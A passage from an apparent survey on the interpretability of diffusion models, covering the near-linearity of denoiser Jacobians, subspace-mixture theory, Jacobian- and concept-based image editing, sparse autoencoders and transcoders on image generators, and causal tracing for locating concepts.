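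The noise level makes the test easier still. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the image has a weight of only about 0.08 at t = 0.7. Dodson and colleagues prove that at high noise the ideal denoiser for any bounded set of images approaches a single linear map. If we write the noisy image as x = x_0 + σ · ε, the map is

x̂_0 ≈ μ + Σ (Σ + σ²I)⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the average image and Σ is the covariance matrix of the images. In these units, t = 0.7 corresponds to σ ≈ 12, and in their CIFAR-10 experiments Dodson and colleagues count everything above 8.4 as high noise. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024) found that the same kind of linear formula approximates trained networks well at moderate to high noise. We should therefore expect near-linearity at t = 0.7 from any good CIFAR-10 denoiser.

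The denoiser's linear map can't stay the same at every noise level and for every image. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) points out that a linear denoiser learns only the mean and covariance of its training images, so it would generate the same images from any two datasets with the same mean and covariance, however different the datasets look. An image generator therefore needs some non-linearity and can be at most locally linear.

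### Why data on one subspace gives a linear denoiser

Chen and colleagues explain both findings by assuming that images vary in only a few ways. In the simplest case, all clean images lie in one subspace. The columns of a matrix M are r orthogonal unit vectors that span this subspace, so every clean image is x_0 = M · c, where c is a list of r coordinates. These coordinates are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

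Multiplying the noisy image x_t by Mᵀ gives its coordinates within the subspace. Each one is

y = √(a_t) · c + √(1 − a_t) · e

where c is now a single coordinate and e is its noise. The variance of y is a_t + (1 − a_t) = 1, and its covariance with c is √(a_t). For bell-curve variables with mean 0, the best guess of c is the covariance divided by the variance, times y, which is √(a_t) · y. The part of x_t outside the subspace is pure noise that reveals nothing about c, so the ideal denoiser discards it. Turning the guessed coordinates back into an image gives the posterior mean:

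x̂_0 = √(a_t) · M Mᵀ x_t

This is exactly linear. Its Jacobian, √(a_t) · M Mᵀ, has rank r and is the same for every image, so on such data a given direction would have the same effect everywhere.

### Why several subspaces make it only locally linear

Photographs of dogs and churches probably don't vary in the same few ways. Chen and colleagues therefore assume several subspaces, a model known as a mixture of low-rank Gaussians. If the subspaces are orthogonal, equally likely and of the same dimension, the posterior mean is

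x̂_0 = √(a_t) · Σ_k w_k · M_k M_kᵀ x_t

w_k = softmax_k [ a_t / (2(1 − a_t)) · ‖M_kᵀ x_t‖² ]

The weight w_k is the probability that the image came from subspace k, and it is larger when more of the noisy image lies in that subspace. The softmax is the only non-linearity in the formula. It comes from Bayes' rule, not from predicting over a vocabulary as in a language model.

Suppose each image consists of three numbers, and one class lies along the first axis and the other along the second. The third number is always pure noise, so changing it doesn't affect the estimate. The Jacobian therefore has rank 2, the total dimension of the two subspaces.

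Take the noisy image (2, 1, 0) at a_t = 0.5. The factor in front of the squared lengths is 0.5, so the scores are 2 and 0.5 and the weights are 0.82 and 0.18. The estimate is 0.71 × (0.82 × 2, 0.18 × 1, 0) = (1.16, 0.13, 0). Now raise the second number by 2 and compare the new estimate with the first-order prediction:

| a_t | Estimate at (2, 1, 0) | Prediction for (2, 3, 0) | True estimate at (2, 3, 0) | Error as a share of the true change |
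|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1.16, 0.13, 0) | (0.73, 0.60, 0) | (0.11, 1.96, 0) | 71% |
| 0.1 (more noise) | (0.34, 0.14, 0) | (0.31, 0.45, 0) | (0.27, 0.54, 0) | 23% |

At a_t = 0.5, the step moves the image from probably belonging to the first class to almost certainly belonging to the second, and the prediction fails. With a step of 0.1 instead of 2, the error is 8%. With more noise, the weights change slowly and the map stays close to linear over a longer distance. This matches the measurements, where the map was most linear at high noise.

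The example also shows that local linearity doesn't imply homogeneity. Well inside the first class, w_1 is close to 1 and the denoiser responds to the first number, while well inside the second class it responds to the second number. The denoiser is nearly linear in both regions, but adding the same vector has different effects. A direction that works on one image should therefore work on others of the same class, such as aligned faces, but may not work on images of another class.

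### Why the rank rises at both ends

In this theory, the rank never exceeds the total dimension of the subspaces. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the measured rank does not fit this bound, since it approaches the full dimension near t = 0 and t = 1.

Fine detail can explain the rise at low noise. In the simplified model of Li and colleagues, each image has a class part and small details of size δ, and the denoiser shrinks the details faster than the class part as the noise grows. For example, an image might have 3,072 dimensions, with 100 for the class part and the rest for details with δ = 0.05. At σ = 0.5, the Jacobian scales class directions by 0.8 and detail directions by 0.01, so 99 directions are enough to pass the 98% threshold, a rank ratio of 0.03. At σ = 0.1, the factors are 0.99 and 0.2. Each detail direction still has little effect, but there are so many that passing the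 threshold takes 2,964 directions, a ratio of 0.96. Real images can therefore give a low rank without lying exactly on a small subspace, as long as most of their variation outside it is smaller than the noise.

The rise near t = 1 probably comes from errors in the network. Converting predicted noise into a clean estimate magnifies these errors, by a factor of more than 150 at the last step of Ho and colleagues' schedule. The clean estimate's true response to the input is tiny there, so the errors can dominate the Jacobian.

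### Which directions the Jacobian picks out

A more general formula doesn't assume subspaces at all. Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, use the fact that the Jacobian of an ideal denoiser is proportional to the covariance of the clean images compatible with the noisy one. In the notation used here,

J = √(a_t) / (1 − a_t) · Cov(x_0 | x_t)

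If the noise hides whether a mouth is open, the images compatible with the noisy input differ around the mouth, and J stretches the direction that separates them. J hardly responds to changes that would move the head if its position is still clear despite the noise. The leading singular vectors therefore describe what remains uncertain about the image, which explains why they often correspond to recognizable features and why they shift from coarse to fine as the noise falls.

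### Trained networks differ from the ideal

The ideal Jacobian depends only on the data and the noise level, so two perfect denoisers for the same images would have identical Jacobians, but those of real networks differ. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares a U-Net with a diffusion transformer that used the same amount of computation, both working directly on pixels. After training on 100,000 images, the two networks removed noise about equally well. But the U-Net's leading eigenvectors were wave-like patterns that followed the shapes in the picture, while the transformer's were sparse and looked random, so at least one of the two Jacobians must be far from ideal. Two architectures can therefore have the same rank ratio without sharing any directions, and Chen and colleagues' curves compare only the number of directions.

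Networks with the same architecture and training data can also differ. Graikos and colleagues computed the ten largest eigenvalues of three transformers trained on ImageNet. The models that generated better images had larger eigenvalues, even though their denoising errors were almost the same. An ideal denoiser has a symmetric Jacobian with no negative eigenvalues, but *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems* (2025) found that trained denoisers deviate from this. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 U-Net, the Jacobian was close to symmetric only below t = 0.1 and between 0.6 and 0.7.

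The data and the loss also don't fully determine what a network should learn. For a finite training set, a network that exactly minimized the loss would output a weighted average of the training images, and a sampler that used it could only reproduce them. Dodson and colleagues trained the same kind of network on 1,000 and on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The network trained on 1,000 images copied training images in 92% of its samples, while the one trained on 50,000 copied none. To learn a subspace of faces instead of memorizing individual faces, a network has to generalize, and its architecture affects how it does so. *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) attributes the wave-like patterns partly to the architecture's built-in preferences, because these patterns appear even on data for which others would work better.

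Some of the linearity can also come from the architecture. *JaRS* (2026) notes that a denoiser without additive constants in its layers satisfies x̂_0 = J · x_t exactly, where the Jacobian J depends on the image. The data explain why a good denoiser should have a low-rank Jacobian that changes slowly, but the architecture also affects the Jacobian it ends up with.

### Editing one region of an image

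Chen and colleagues turned these properties into an editing method, LOCO Edit:

1. Use DDIM inversion to take a photograph to a noise level between about t = 0.5 and t = 0.7.
2. Mark a region, such as the eyes. Compute the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian for that region of the clean estimate only, and pick one, v.
3. Find the five directions that most affect the rest of the picture, and remove from v whatever lies along them.
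4. Add the result to the noisy image once, at strength λ, and denoise as usual.

Step 3 is called null-space projection because the null space of a matrix contains the vectors that the matrix maps to zero. Haas and colleagues used the same kind of correction to reduce side effects, but here each direction removed would have changed something outside the region. Five directions don't cover everything that affects the rest of the picture, so the edit is only approximately confined to the region.

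People judged whether each edit to a celebrity face changed a single feature, such as the eyes or hair. LOCO Edit succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 47% for Kwon and colleagues' method and 32% for the h-space method of Park and colleagues. When the researchers added the same vectors to other faces, the success rates were 91%, 58% and 14%. The criterion favours LOCO Edit, which uses a mask, because the other two methods were not designed for local edits.

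This is better evidence than the linearity scores, because the edits follow directions that matter and people judged the changes themselves. But the edits are small. Their strengths go up to 15, while a noisy image of 256 × 256 × 3 numbers typically has a length of about 443, so an edit moves the image by at most about 3% of its length. The vectors also look like the features they change. A vector for the lips is shaped like lips, which suggests that it is a pattern of pixels at a particular place. The vectors still worked after moderate shifts in position, but adding one did almost nothing when the target image lacked the feature.

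### Concept Algebra

In *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2023) start from named concepts rather than singular vectors, which have no labels. They work with the score, the gradient of the log probability density at a noisy image y, which is proportional to the predicted noise. They represent a prompt as the whole score function, which assigns a vector to every possible y.

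Suppose style determines one part of a picture, content determines another, and the two parts can vary separately. Wang and colleagues call this causal separability. The probability density is then a product of a style factor, a content factor and a factor for everything else. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and so does its gradient:

score(style, content) = score_style + score_content + rest

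Changing the style changes only the first term. At each y, the possible changes span a subspace for style. A concept with L possible values needs at most L − 1 dimensions, so a concept with two values needs only one.

To find the subspace, the researchers run the denoiser on the same noisy image with prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a man" and "a woman", and subtract the outputs. They then replace the part of the original score that lies in the subspace:

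s_edited = (I − P) · s_original + P · s_new

where P projects a vector onto the subspace. Suppose the style subspace is the first axis, the score for "a nuclear power plant" is (1, 2), and the score for "Baroque painting" is (−1, 5). The edited score is (−1, 2), which takes its style from the second prompt and its content from the first.

Wang and colleagues tried concept algebra in Stable Diffusion on 49 unlikely combinations of content and style. Ten raters compared its images with those from two alternatives, one that wrote both content and style into the prompt and one that added the style's score without a projection. On average, the raters preferred concept algebra 48% of the time and each alternative 16%, and found all the images bad 20% of the time.

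The theory also predicts that the method will fail for some concepts. Male and female deer differ in their antlers, whereas men and women differ in other ways, so no part of a picture shows sex independently of species. When the researchers tried to edit sex across deer and people, the method failed as predicted. This is only one example, but most work on directions lacks this kind of evidence, in which a theory specifies in advance which concepts shouldn't work.

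Causal separability is a strong requirement because it has to hold at every noise level, not only for clean images. Noise is added to pixels rather than to style and content, so two parts that are separate in a clean image may not be separate in a noisy one.

Victor Veitch co-wrote both this paper and the theory by Park, Choe and Veitch about the last layer of language models. Both rely on concepts that can vary independently and on a logarithm that turns products into sums. The sum appears in a language model's log-odds between two words, which softmax makes into a dot product, and in a diffusion model's score, which the network learns by predicting noise. Wang and colleagues argue that the structure comes from probability theory, not from any specific architecture or algorithm.

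A concept is a single subspace in the space of score functions, but it gives a different set of vectors at each noisy image, so one steering vector may not work on every image. The method recomputes these vectors at every step, much as classifier-free guidance does.

### From the output to the hidden layers

Both theories give a reason to expect linear structure even in models without a vocabulary or next-token prediction. Chen and colleagues' explanation requires images that vary in few ways and a squared-error loss, and Concept Algebra requires concepts that affect separate parts of the picture. But they describe only what the denoiser computes, and a network can compute a linear function without representing its input linearly in its hidden activations. For example, suppose a network takes a number x, computes a hidden activation h = x³, and outputs the cube root of h. The output always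 equals the input, so the map is linear. Yet adding 1 to h raises the output from 0 to 1 when x = 0, and only from 2 to about 2.08 when x = 2, so the effect of a fixed change to h depends on the input.

A low-rank map doesn't imply low-dimensional activations. The first half of a network could preserve all 3,072 dimensions of a noisy image and the second half could discard most of them. The Jacobian of the whole network would look the same if the first half had discarded them instead.

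The last layer of a diffusion transformer is a linear map, so it links a subspace of the predicted noise to a set of directions in the normalized activation that enters the layer. In the largest model of Peebles and Xie, a token has 1,152 numbers but its patch has only 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 noise values. Most directions in the activation therefore have no effect on the predicted noise, and the link covers only a small part of what the token may represent.

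For U-Nets, Chen and colleagues found that the map from the noisy image to h-space is nearly linear on CIFAR-10 and has low rank between t = 0.2 and t = 0.7. A change of a given length in h-space affected the estimated clean image far less than a change of the same length in the noisy image, so they chose to edit the noisy image. The two lengths are in different units, though, so this doesn't show that h-space matters less. Wang and colleagues leave open how h-space relates to their score subspaces.

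Li and colleagues do connect the two in theory, by analysing a simplified network. Its hidden features are the projections of the noisy image onto each class's subspace, each multiplied by a weight for that class, so subspaces of images become subspaces of activations. But they chose that design, so their proof doesn't show that an ordinary U-Net or transformer would learn it.

One could test the connection directly by moving many noisy images along a direction that opens the mouth, recording how the activations at a hidden layer change, and measuring the cosines between those changes. If the cosines are high, adding the average change at that layer should open the mouth in new images without changing the input. The subspace theory predicts that this will work best among images that vary in the same ways, so the test should include both aligned faces and a mixed collection such as ImageNet.

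## Decomposing activations into sparse features

The singular vectors of a Jacobian describe one image at one noise level. To find directions that recur across a dataset, researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The method comes from work on language models, and researchers have since applied it to image generators and diffusion language models.

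### More concepts than dimensions

Activations in the central part of SDXL have 1,280 numbers, so at most 1,280 directions can be orthogonal to each other. A network that can draw sneakers, brooches and stadium seating probably needs more concepts than that. Superposition is the idea that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly orthogonal. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) cites a result that d dimensions can contain at least exp(d · ε² / 8) directions whose pairwise dot products are at most ε. With d = 1,280 and ε = 0.3, that is about 1.8 million directions.

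Superposition makes features interfere with one another. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, with directions a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87) and c = (−0.5, −0.87), a simple non-linear rule worked as long as only one feature was present. If a and b are both present with strength 2, the activation is (1, 1.73) and its dot products with a, b and c are 1, 1 and −2, so a and b each appear half as strong as they are. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are present at once.

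### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to recover the directions and their strengths from the activations alone. In the version that Surkov and colleagues use, an encoder turns the activation h into a long list of coefficients s, and a decoder turns s back into an approximation h′:

s = ReLU(TopK(W_enc · (h − b_pre) + b_act))

h′ = W_dec · s + b_pre

TopK keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction of length 1, called a feature, and its coefficient gives its strength. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets b_pre and b_act to reduce the squared error ‖h − h′‖² over millions of activations. An extra loss term reactivates features that no longer activate on any input.

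Training uses no labels, so researchers look at the images that activate a feature most to find out what it represents. They usually measure reconstruction by explained variance, the share of the variation in h that h′ reproduces.

### Choices that a diffusion model forces

In a language model, an SAE usually takes the activation at one token. An image generator has a grid of positions instead, and most studies treat each position as a separate example and use one dictionary for all of them. Surkov and colleagues ran 1.5 million prompts through SDXL Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs only one to four steps. Each image gave a 16 × 16 grid of activations per block, or 384 million per block across all prompts. *Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2025) averaged over the grid, so each image gave one activation. Averaging keeps information about what is in the picture but loses where it is.

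Experimenters also have to choose whether to decompose the residual stream or what one block adds to it. Surkov and colleagues decompose what a block adds, so each feature they find is something that block contributes. They removed each of the U-Net's 11 cross-attention blocks in turn and chose to study the four whose removal changed the pictures most. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, also decompose what individual blocks add, using the central block of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and one block on either side. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, decompose the whole residual stream of diffusion transformers, which includes the output of all earlier blocks.

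The hardest choice is how to handle noise levels. Tinaz and colleagues train a separate SAE at each of three levels, so feature 12 at one level is unrelated to feature 12 at another. Surkov and colleagues train on one-step generation and reuse the dictionary in other settings. *TIDE* uses one dictionary for all timesteps and gives its encoder the timestep as an input. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) joins the activations from six noise levels into one long vector, so each feature is a sequence of six directions, one per level.

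### How much a few features reproduce

With 20 of 5,120 features active at a time, the SAEs of Tinaz and colleagues explain about half of the variance:

| Block of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | First step | Middle step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the centre | 60.5% | 45.1% | 44.8% |
| Centre | 63.3% | 57.0% | 57.3% |
| After the centre | 65.3% | 52.9% | 52.5% |

As a baseline for these scores, the best 20 of 5,120 random directions in 1,280 dimensions can reproduce only about 12% of a vector's squared length. The learned dictionaries do much better, so the activations have structure that such dictionaries can capture. The half that the dictionaries don't reproduce could consist of rare concepts, concepts that aren't represented as directions, or meaningless variation, and the score doesn't show which.

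High explained variance can also be misleading. Xu and colleagues trained 150 SAEs on two one-step diffusion transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt, covering five layers, three types of SAE and five ways of preparing the activations. One SAE explained 99.97% of the variance but used only 1.5% of its features, and only 0.5% of a sample of its features were active in at least 64 different images.

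A few very large activations could produce such a result. If 1% of patches have activations 100 times as long as the others, they account for 99% of the total squared length, and an SAE can score 99% by reconstructing those patches alone. Butt and colleagues found outliers of about this size in FLUX.1. The D-Scope dictionaries generally used more features when the average activation was subtracted before training.

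### What the features represent

Surkov and colleagues checked whether the images that activate a feature resemble each other. They drew ten images from the 5% that activated each feature most and averaged the CLIP similarity between pairs. They did the same for neurons, the individual numbers inside the blocks' feed-forward layers:

| Block of SDXL Turbo | Apparent role | SAE features | Neurons |
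|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | Unclear, perhaps abstract relations | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | Local detail | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and style | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Random images scored 0.57 and images from the same prompt scored 0.89. The first 50 principal components in down.2.1 scored 0.66, so the SAE features there are more specific than either simple alternative.

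The researchers identified the blocks' roles mainly by removing blocks and turning single features up or down. Editing features in up.0.1 changed the picture roughly three to five times as much where they were active as elsewhere, depending on the strength of the edit. For features in down.2.1, the ratio was only about 1.3. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, wrote captions for the features in down.2.1. When the researchers generated images from prompts that matched a feature's caption, the feature was active somewhere in 60% of them, compared with 6% for random prompts. Features therefore often stay inactive when the concept in their caption should be present, though some captions may be wrong.

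*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) argues against naming features by the images that activate them most. Smiling also changes the cheeks and eyes, so a feature that is active on smiling faces could represent any of the three. *CASL* instead uses CLIP to learn which SAE features matter for a named concept. Its smile edits changed the smile 4.5 times as much as other attributes on average, compared with 3.2 times for the h-space method of Kwon and colleagues. But the size of each edit depends on the image's own coefficients, so this doesn't test a fixed vector.

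The layer also affects how specific the features are. Kim and colleagues numbered the classes in three image collections, took the ten images that activated each feature most, and computed the standard deviation of their class numbers. Lower scores mean purer features:

| Layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Pet breeds | Caltech-101 objects | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 9.5 | 9.4 | 25.4 |
| First stage after the centre | 9.9 | 15.7 | 29.1 |
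| Second stage | 8.6 | 21.3 | 34.3 |
| Third stage | 9.7 | 25.6 | 36.4 |

Features for broad categories are purest at the centre of the network, and features for breeds are purest two stages later. The best noise level is timestep 25 of 1,000 for breeds and timestep 200 for Caltech-101. However, the purity score uses class numbers, which are arbitrary, so a feature that mixes breeds 3 and 4 looks purer than one that mixes breeds 3 and 30. With 37 breeds, ten random images would score about 10, so the differences between layers on pets are hard to interpret. On ImageNet, random images would score about 280, so the features there follow the classes.

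A small convolutional classifier gave clearer results on breeds, with 70% accuracy at the centre of the U-Net and 89% two stages later. It also reached 89% at block 14, in the middle of a diffusion transformer. The U-Net had SAE features for poses and camera angles, such as dogs seen from the side, but Kim and colleagues found none in the early or late blocks of the transformer. They suggest that this is because transformers have weaker built-in assumptions about space. However, the two models also had different training data, so the architecture may not be the cause.

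### The layout is readable at the first step

Tinaz and colleagues used SAE features to predict where objects would appear in the finished picture. They generated 40,000 images, used other networks to outline the objects, and named a feature after an object if the area where the feature was active overlapped enough with the object. For a new image, they compared each noun in the prompt with the names of the features active at each position.

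At the first of 50 steps, when the denoiser's estimate of the clean image showed no recognizable objects, the predicted and actual regions had an mIoU of about 0.26. Accuracy rose until about the middle of generation and then levelled off. The initial score is modest, and since main objects tend to be near the centre, a fixed central shape would be a useful comparison. The early signal is plausible because, with DDIM, the prompt and the starting noise already determine the final image.

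### Editing images with features

To test whether the features affect the picture, Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine an object to one quarter of it. At the U-Net's central block, they added the object's features inside that quarter and subtracted them elsewhere. In a second test, they added a single feature for a cartoon, beach or painting look at every position. They scored the first test with ten objects and the second with 1,000 prompts:

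| Steps edited | Object in the chosen quarter | Style score went up | Average gain in style score | Change to the picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

Early edits can move objects into the intended quarter of the picture more often than the 25% expected by chance. A style edit made early rearranges the picture without giving it the intended style, while the same edit made in the middle stage changes the style and mostly leaves the layout alone. Late edits affect only texture. The stages aren't perfectly comparable, because the layout edits were ten times as strong early on as in the middle, and any gain in style counted as a success, however small.

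Surkov and colleagues compared edits made with SAE features against simpler methods. They took 296 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a bunny with big eyes and a pig with big eyes, and generated both images from the same noise. They then found the features that differed most between the two images and moved them from one into the other. In eight of nine kinds of edit, SAE features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than neurons did for the same amount of visual change. The exception was deleting objects, where the object often moved elsewhere instead of disappearing.

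The features also beat a baseline that transferred the whole activation difference in the edited region, but Surkov and colleagues call this baseline highly effective. As they transferred more features, the result approached the baseline's, apart from reconstruction error. The SAE's advantage is that it allows a partial edit.

This method needs both images before it can choose features, whereas Xu and colleagues chose a feature from a text description. Using SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP, they averaged the embeddings of the image patches that activate each feature most, and picked the feature whose average best matched the text. Matching "red dress" directly tends to find dress features, so they also tried subtracting the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" first. They then added the chosen feature's direction to the patches inside the object's outline at every step.

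Their benchmark has 100 changes of colour, material, pattern and similar attributes, each in ten contexts. The table gives the average gain in similarity between the edited region and the description, multiplied by 1,000:

| Generator | Direct match | Match after subtraction | Full activation difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA-Sprint | 21.8 | 30.6 | 38.8 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 17.9 | 19.9 | 29.0 |
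| SANA | 19.8 | 28.4 | 34.8 |

One direction from the dictionary achieved 69 to 82% of the gain from a difference computed separately for each pair of images, and up to 86% with the best dictionary. This is good evidence for steering with fixed directions in diffusion transformers. The scores are somewhat inflated because Xu and colleagues picked the best strength for each case. Testing a random direction with the same choice of strengths would show by how much. Better matching also didn't consistently keep the rest of the image unchanged.

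### Features over several steps

The SANA results also show transfer between models, because those dictionaries were learned from SANA-Sprint, its one-step version. Surkov and colleagues similarly found that dictionaries learned from one-step SDXL Turbo still explained most of the variance they had explained at one step when the model ran for four, and that they also worked on ordinary SDXL with 20 steps. The coefficients changed little from one step to the next for most of the process.

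Ordinary SDXL uses classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the difference between the runs with and without the prompt, so a feature added to both largely cancels out. To make edits work, Surkov and colleagues added the feature to the run with the prompt and subtracted it from the other.

If activations change slowly, an SAE trained on the whole sequence of steps spends most of its features on information that simply persists. Yeung and colleagues remove that information first. For each step after the first, they predict the activation a_i from the previous one and keep only the error:

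r_i = a_i − (W_i · a_(i−1) + b_i)

The SAE decomposes the first activation together with five errors. Each error is the part of a later activation that the previous activation doesn't linearly predict. Removing the predictable part is different from removing the average effect of the timestep. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the predictions accounted for 67% of the variance.

The new SAE explained less of the activations than an ordinary SAE trained on the original sequences (47% against 58%), but more of the errors (31% against 18%). Its features were also more closely tied to particular moments. For 64% of them, at least three fifths of the effect fell on a single transition between steps, compared with 4% of the ordinary SAE's features.

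Yeung and colleagues checked the timing by switching the prompt partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known steps. They trained a classifier to identify the step from the change in the coefficients:

| What the classifier reads | Accuracy (guessing gives 25%) | Accuracy with the size of the change removed |
|---|---|---|
| New SAE | 45% | 54% |
| Ordinary SAE | 31% | 27% |
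| Activations themselves | – | 60% |

Five features from the new SAE identified which of three possible steps a diffusion transformer was on 62% of the time, compared with 54% for an SAE in the style of *TIDE*. The new SAE's features worked about as well for steering as those of the other designs.

In this method, a feature is a path of directions linked by the matrices W_i, which can rotate a direction from step to step. The method's success is therefore compatible with the rotating steering vectors in *SHIFT* and doesn't require a feature to keep one direction at all noise levels. The two SAEs found different features in the same activations, so the features partly reflect how the researcher measures error.

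### Tracing how one feature leads to another

SAEs find features in separate layers but don't show how an earlier feature produces a later one, because non-linear feed-forward layers lie between the two. Suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(x + y − 1), where x and y are the strengths of two features. Raising x from 0 to 1 has no effect if y = 0 but raises the output by 1 if y = 1. The effect of x therefore depends on y, and an SAE feature usually involves many such neurons.

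*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) replaces the feed-forward layers with transcoders. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing one activation. If the attention weights, the normalization and the set of active features are held fixed for a given image and step, the rest of the computation is linear, so one feature's contribution to another is its strength times a weight. In six comparisons on FLUX.1-schnell, transcoders were as accurate as SAEs or slightly more accurate for the same number of active features.

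Mazur and colleagues traced 20 image features back to their sources at each of four steps and found that the text stream's influence fell from 90% to 5%, as mentioned earlier. Suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of the images, while suppressing them in the last two never removed it.

They also used the traces to fix pictures in which a usual colour overrides the requested one, such as a white stop sign that comes out red. They suppressed the image feature for red together with three text features, and compared ways of choosing those three over 240 images each:

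| How they chose the three extra features | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36% | 63% | 1% |
| None, only the red feature | 56% | 44% | 0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64% | 35% | 0% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23% | 1% | 76% |
| Most often active together with red | 77% | 2% | 22% |
| Traced links | 82% | 4% | 14% |

An SAE user could apply the three middle methods of choosing features without tracing. The difference between 82% and 77% is not statistically significant, so the main benefit of tracing here is that it destroyed fewer objects. The interventions were also extreme, since they multiplied each feature's strength by −80, when multiplying by 0 would have removed it.

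The traces are also incomplete. For image features, known features accounted for 46% of the value being explained, and reconstruction errors and untraced paths accounted for 30%.

### What a good reconstruction shows about linearity

An SAE reconstructs every activation as a sum of directions, whatever shape the activations have. If a concept lies on a curve, the SAE can cover the curve with many features, each responsible for a short stretch. Suppose the activations lie evenly around a circle, the features point at evenly spaced places on it, and only one is active at a time:

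| Features around the circle | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| 4 | 82% |
| 8 | 95% |
| 16 | 98.7% |
| 32 | 99.7% |

If the circle represented the time on a clock, each feature would respond to a narrow range of times. The images that activate it most would look alike, and adding it strongly enough would push the picture towards those times. The features would pass tests of reconstruction, interpretability and steering, even though no single direction represents the time. Real networks can have such shapes, since Claude 3.5 Haiku represents character counts along a winding curve.

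The number of features and the similarity between them are easily checked signs of whether a quantity lies on a straight axis or a curve. A straight axis needs one feature, or two if it runs both ways, because coefficients can't be negative. This number stays the same however accurate the reconstruction must be, whereas a curve needs more features as the required accuracy rises. Neighbouring features on a curve also point in similar directions. With 16 features evenly spaced around a circle, adjacent ones have a cosine similarity of 0.92.

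Other features may come from how the SAE is trained. Tinaz and colleagues found some that were active only in certain corners or along the edges, regardless of what the image showed. They suspect that an SAE forced to use k features uses these to reach that number when it can't find enough meaningful ones. Training an SAE on a denoiser with random weights would show which features arise without the denoiser having learned anything. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg used the same control for their depth probes.

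SAEs for language models have similar weaknesses. According to Xu and colleagues, results from the SAEBench tests show that better reconstruction with fewer active features doesn't reliably improve performance on practical tasks. They also cite evidence that the features that respond to a concept may differ from those that produce it when amplified. Another problem is absorption. Training rewards an SAE for using few features, so a "dog" feature may include everything that "animal" would have added, leaving the "animal" feature inactive on dogs.

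The SAE results therefore support the limited claim that many fixed directions in diffusion models respond to recognizable content and change the picture in related ways. To test whether a particular concept, such as camera angle, is linear, one could turn the camera in small steps in Ding's rendered scenes and record the coefficients. A single coefficient that rises steadily would indicate a straight axis. If a series of features switched on and off in turn, the earlier tests would be needed to tell a curve from separate states.

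## Locating the layers that carry a concept

Researchers have to choose a layer before they can probe it, steer it or train a sparse autoencoder on it. Localization is the search for the layers or components that carry a concept. It assumes that a few of them carry most of the concept, which is a separate assumption from linearity. For example, if each of 20 blocks adds the same small vector to the residual stream when a face smiles, the concept is a single direction, but each block supplies only a twentieth of it. A concept can also be local without being linear. If only one layer marks smiles, and it does so by moving an activation far from zero, either positive or negative, no linear probe can read the concept.

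### Causal tracing and prompt swapping

Causal tracing damages the input and checks which component can repair the output:

1. **Clean run.** Give a language model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save all its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** Add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model no longer answers "Seattle".
3. **Restored run.** Repeat the corrupted run, but set one component's activation to its clean value and let the rest of the network run normally.
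4. **Measure the recovery**, called the indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(Seattle | corrupted, one activation restored) − P(Seattle | corrupted)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted one. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.4, the indirect effect would be 0.399, or 43% of the probability lost to the noise. For an image generator, the usual score is the CLIP similarity between the restored image and the original caption.

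In prompt swapping, the experimenter generates an image from "a house in the style of Van Gogh" but gives a few chosen blocks the vectors for a neutral prompt, such as "a painting". If the style disappears, those blocks were needed to produce it.

The two methods can disagree even when both work perfectly. Suppose two layers, A and B, both receive the concept, and a later layer combines their outputs:

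| How the later layer combines A and B | Restore only A | Withhold the concept only from A |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | Full recovery | No change |
| Both are needed | No recovery | Concept disappears |
| It adds them | Half recovery | Half the effect remains |

In the first row, tracing finds two sites and swapping finds none. In the second row, the results are reversed. Anyone who calls a concept "localized" or "distributed" therefore needs to specify the method.

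### Factual recall in language models

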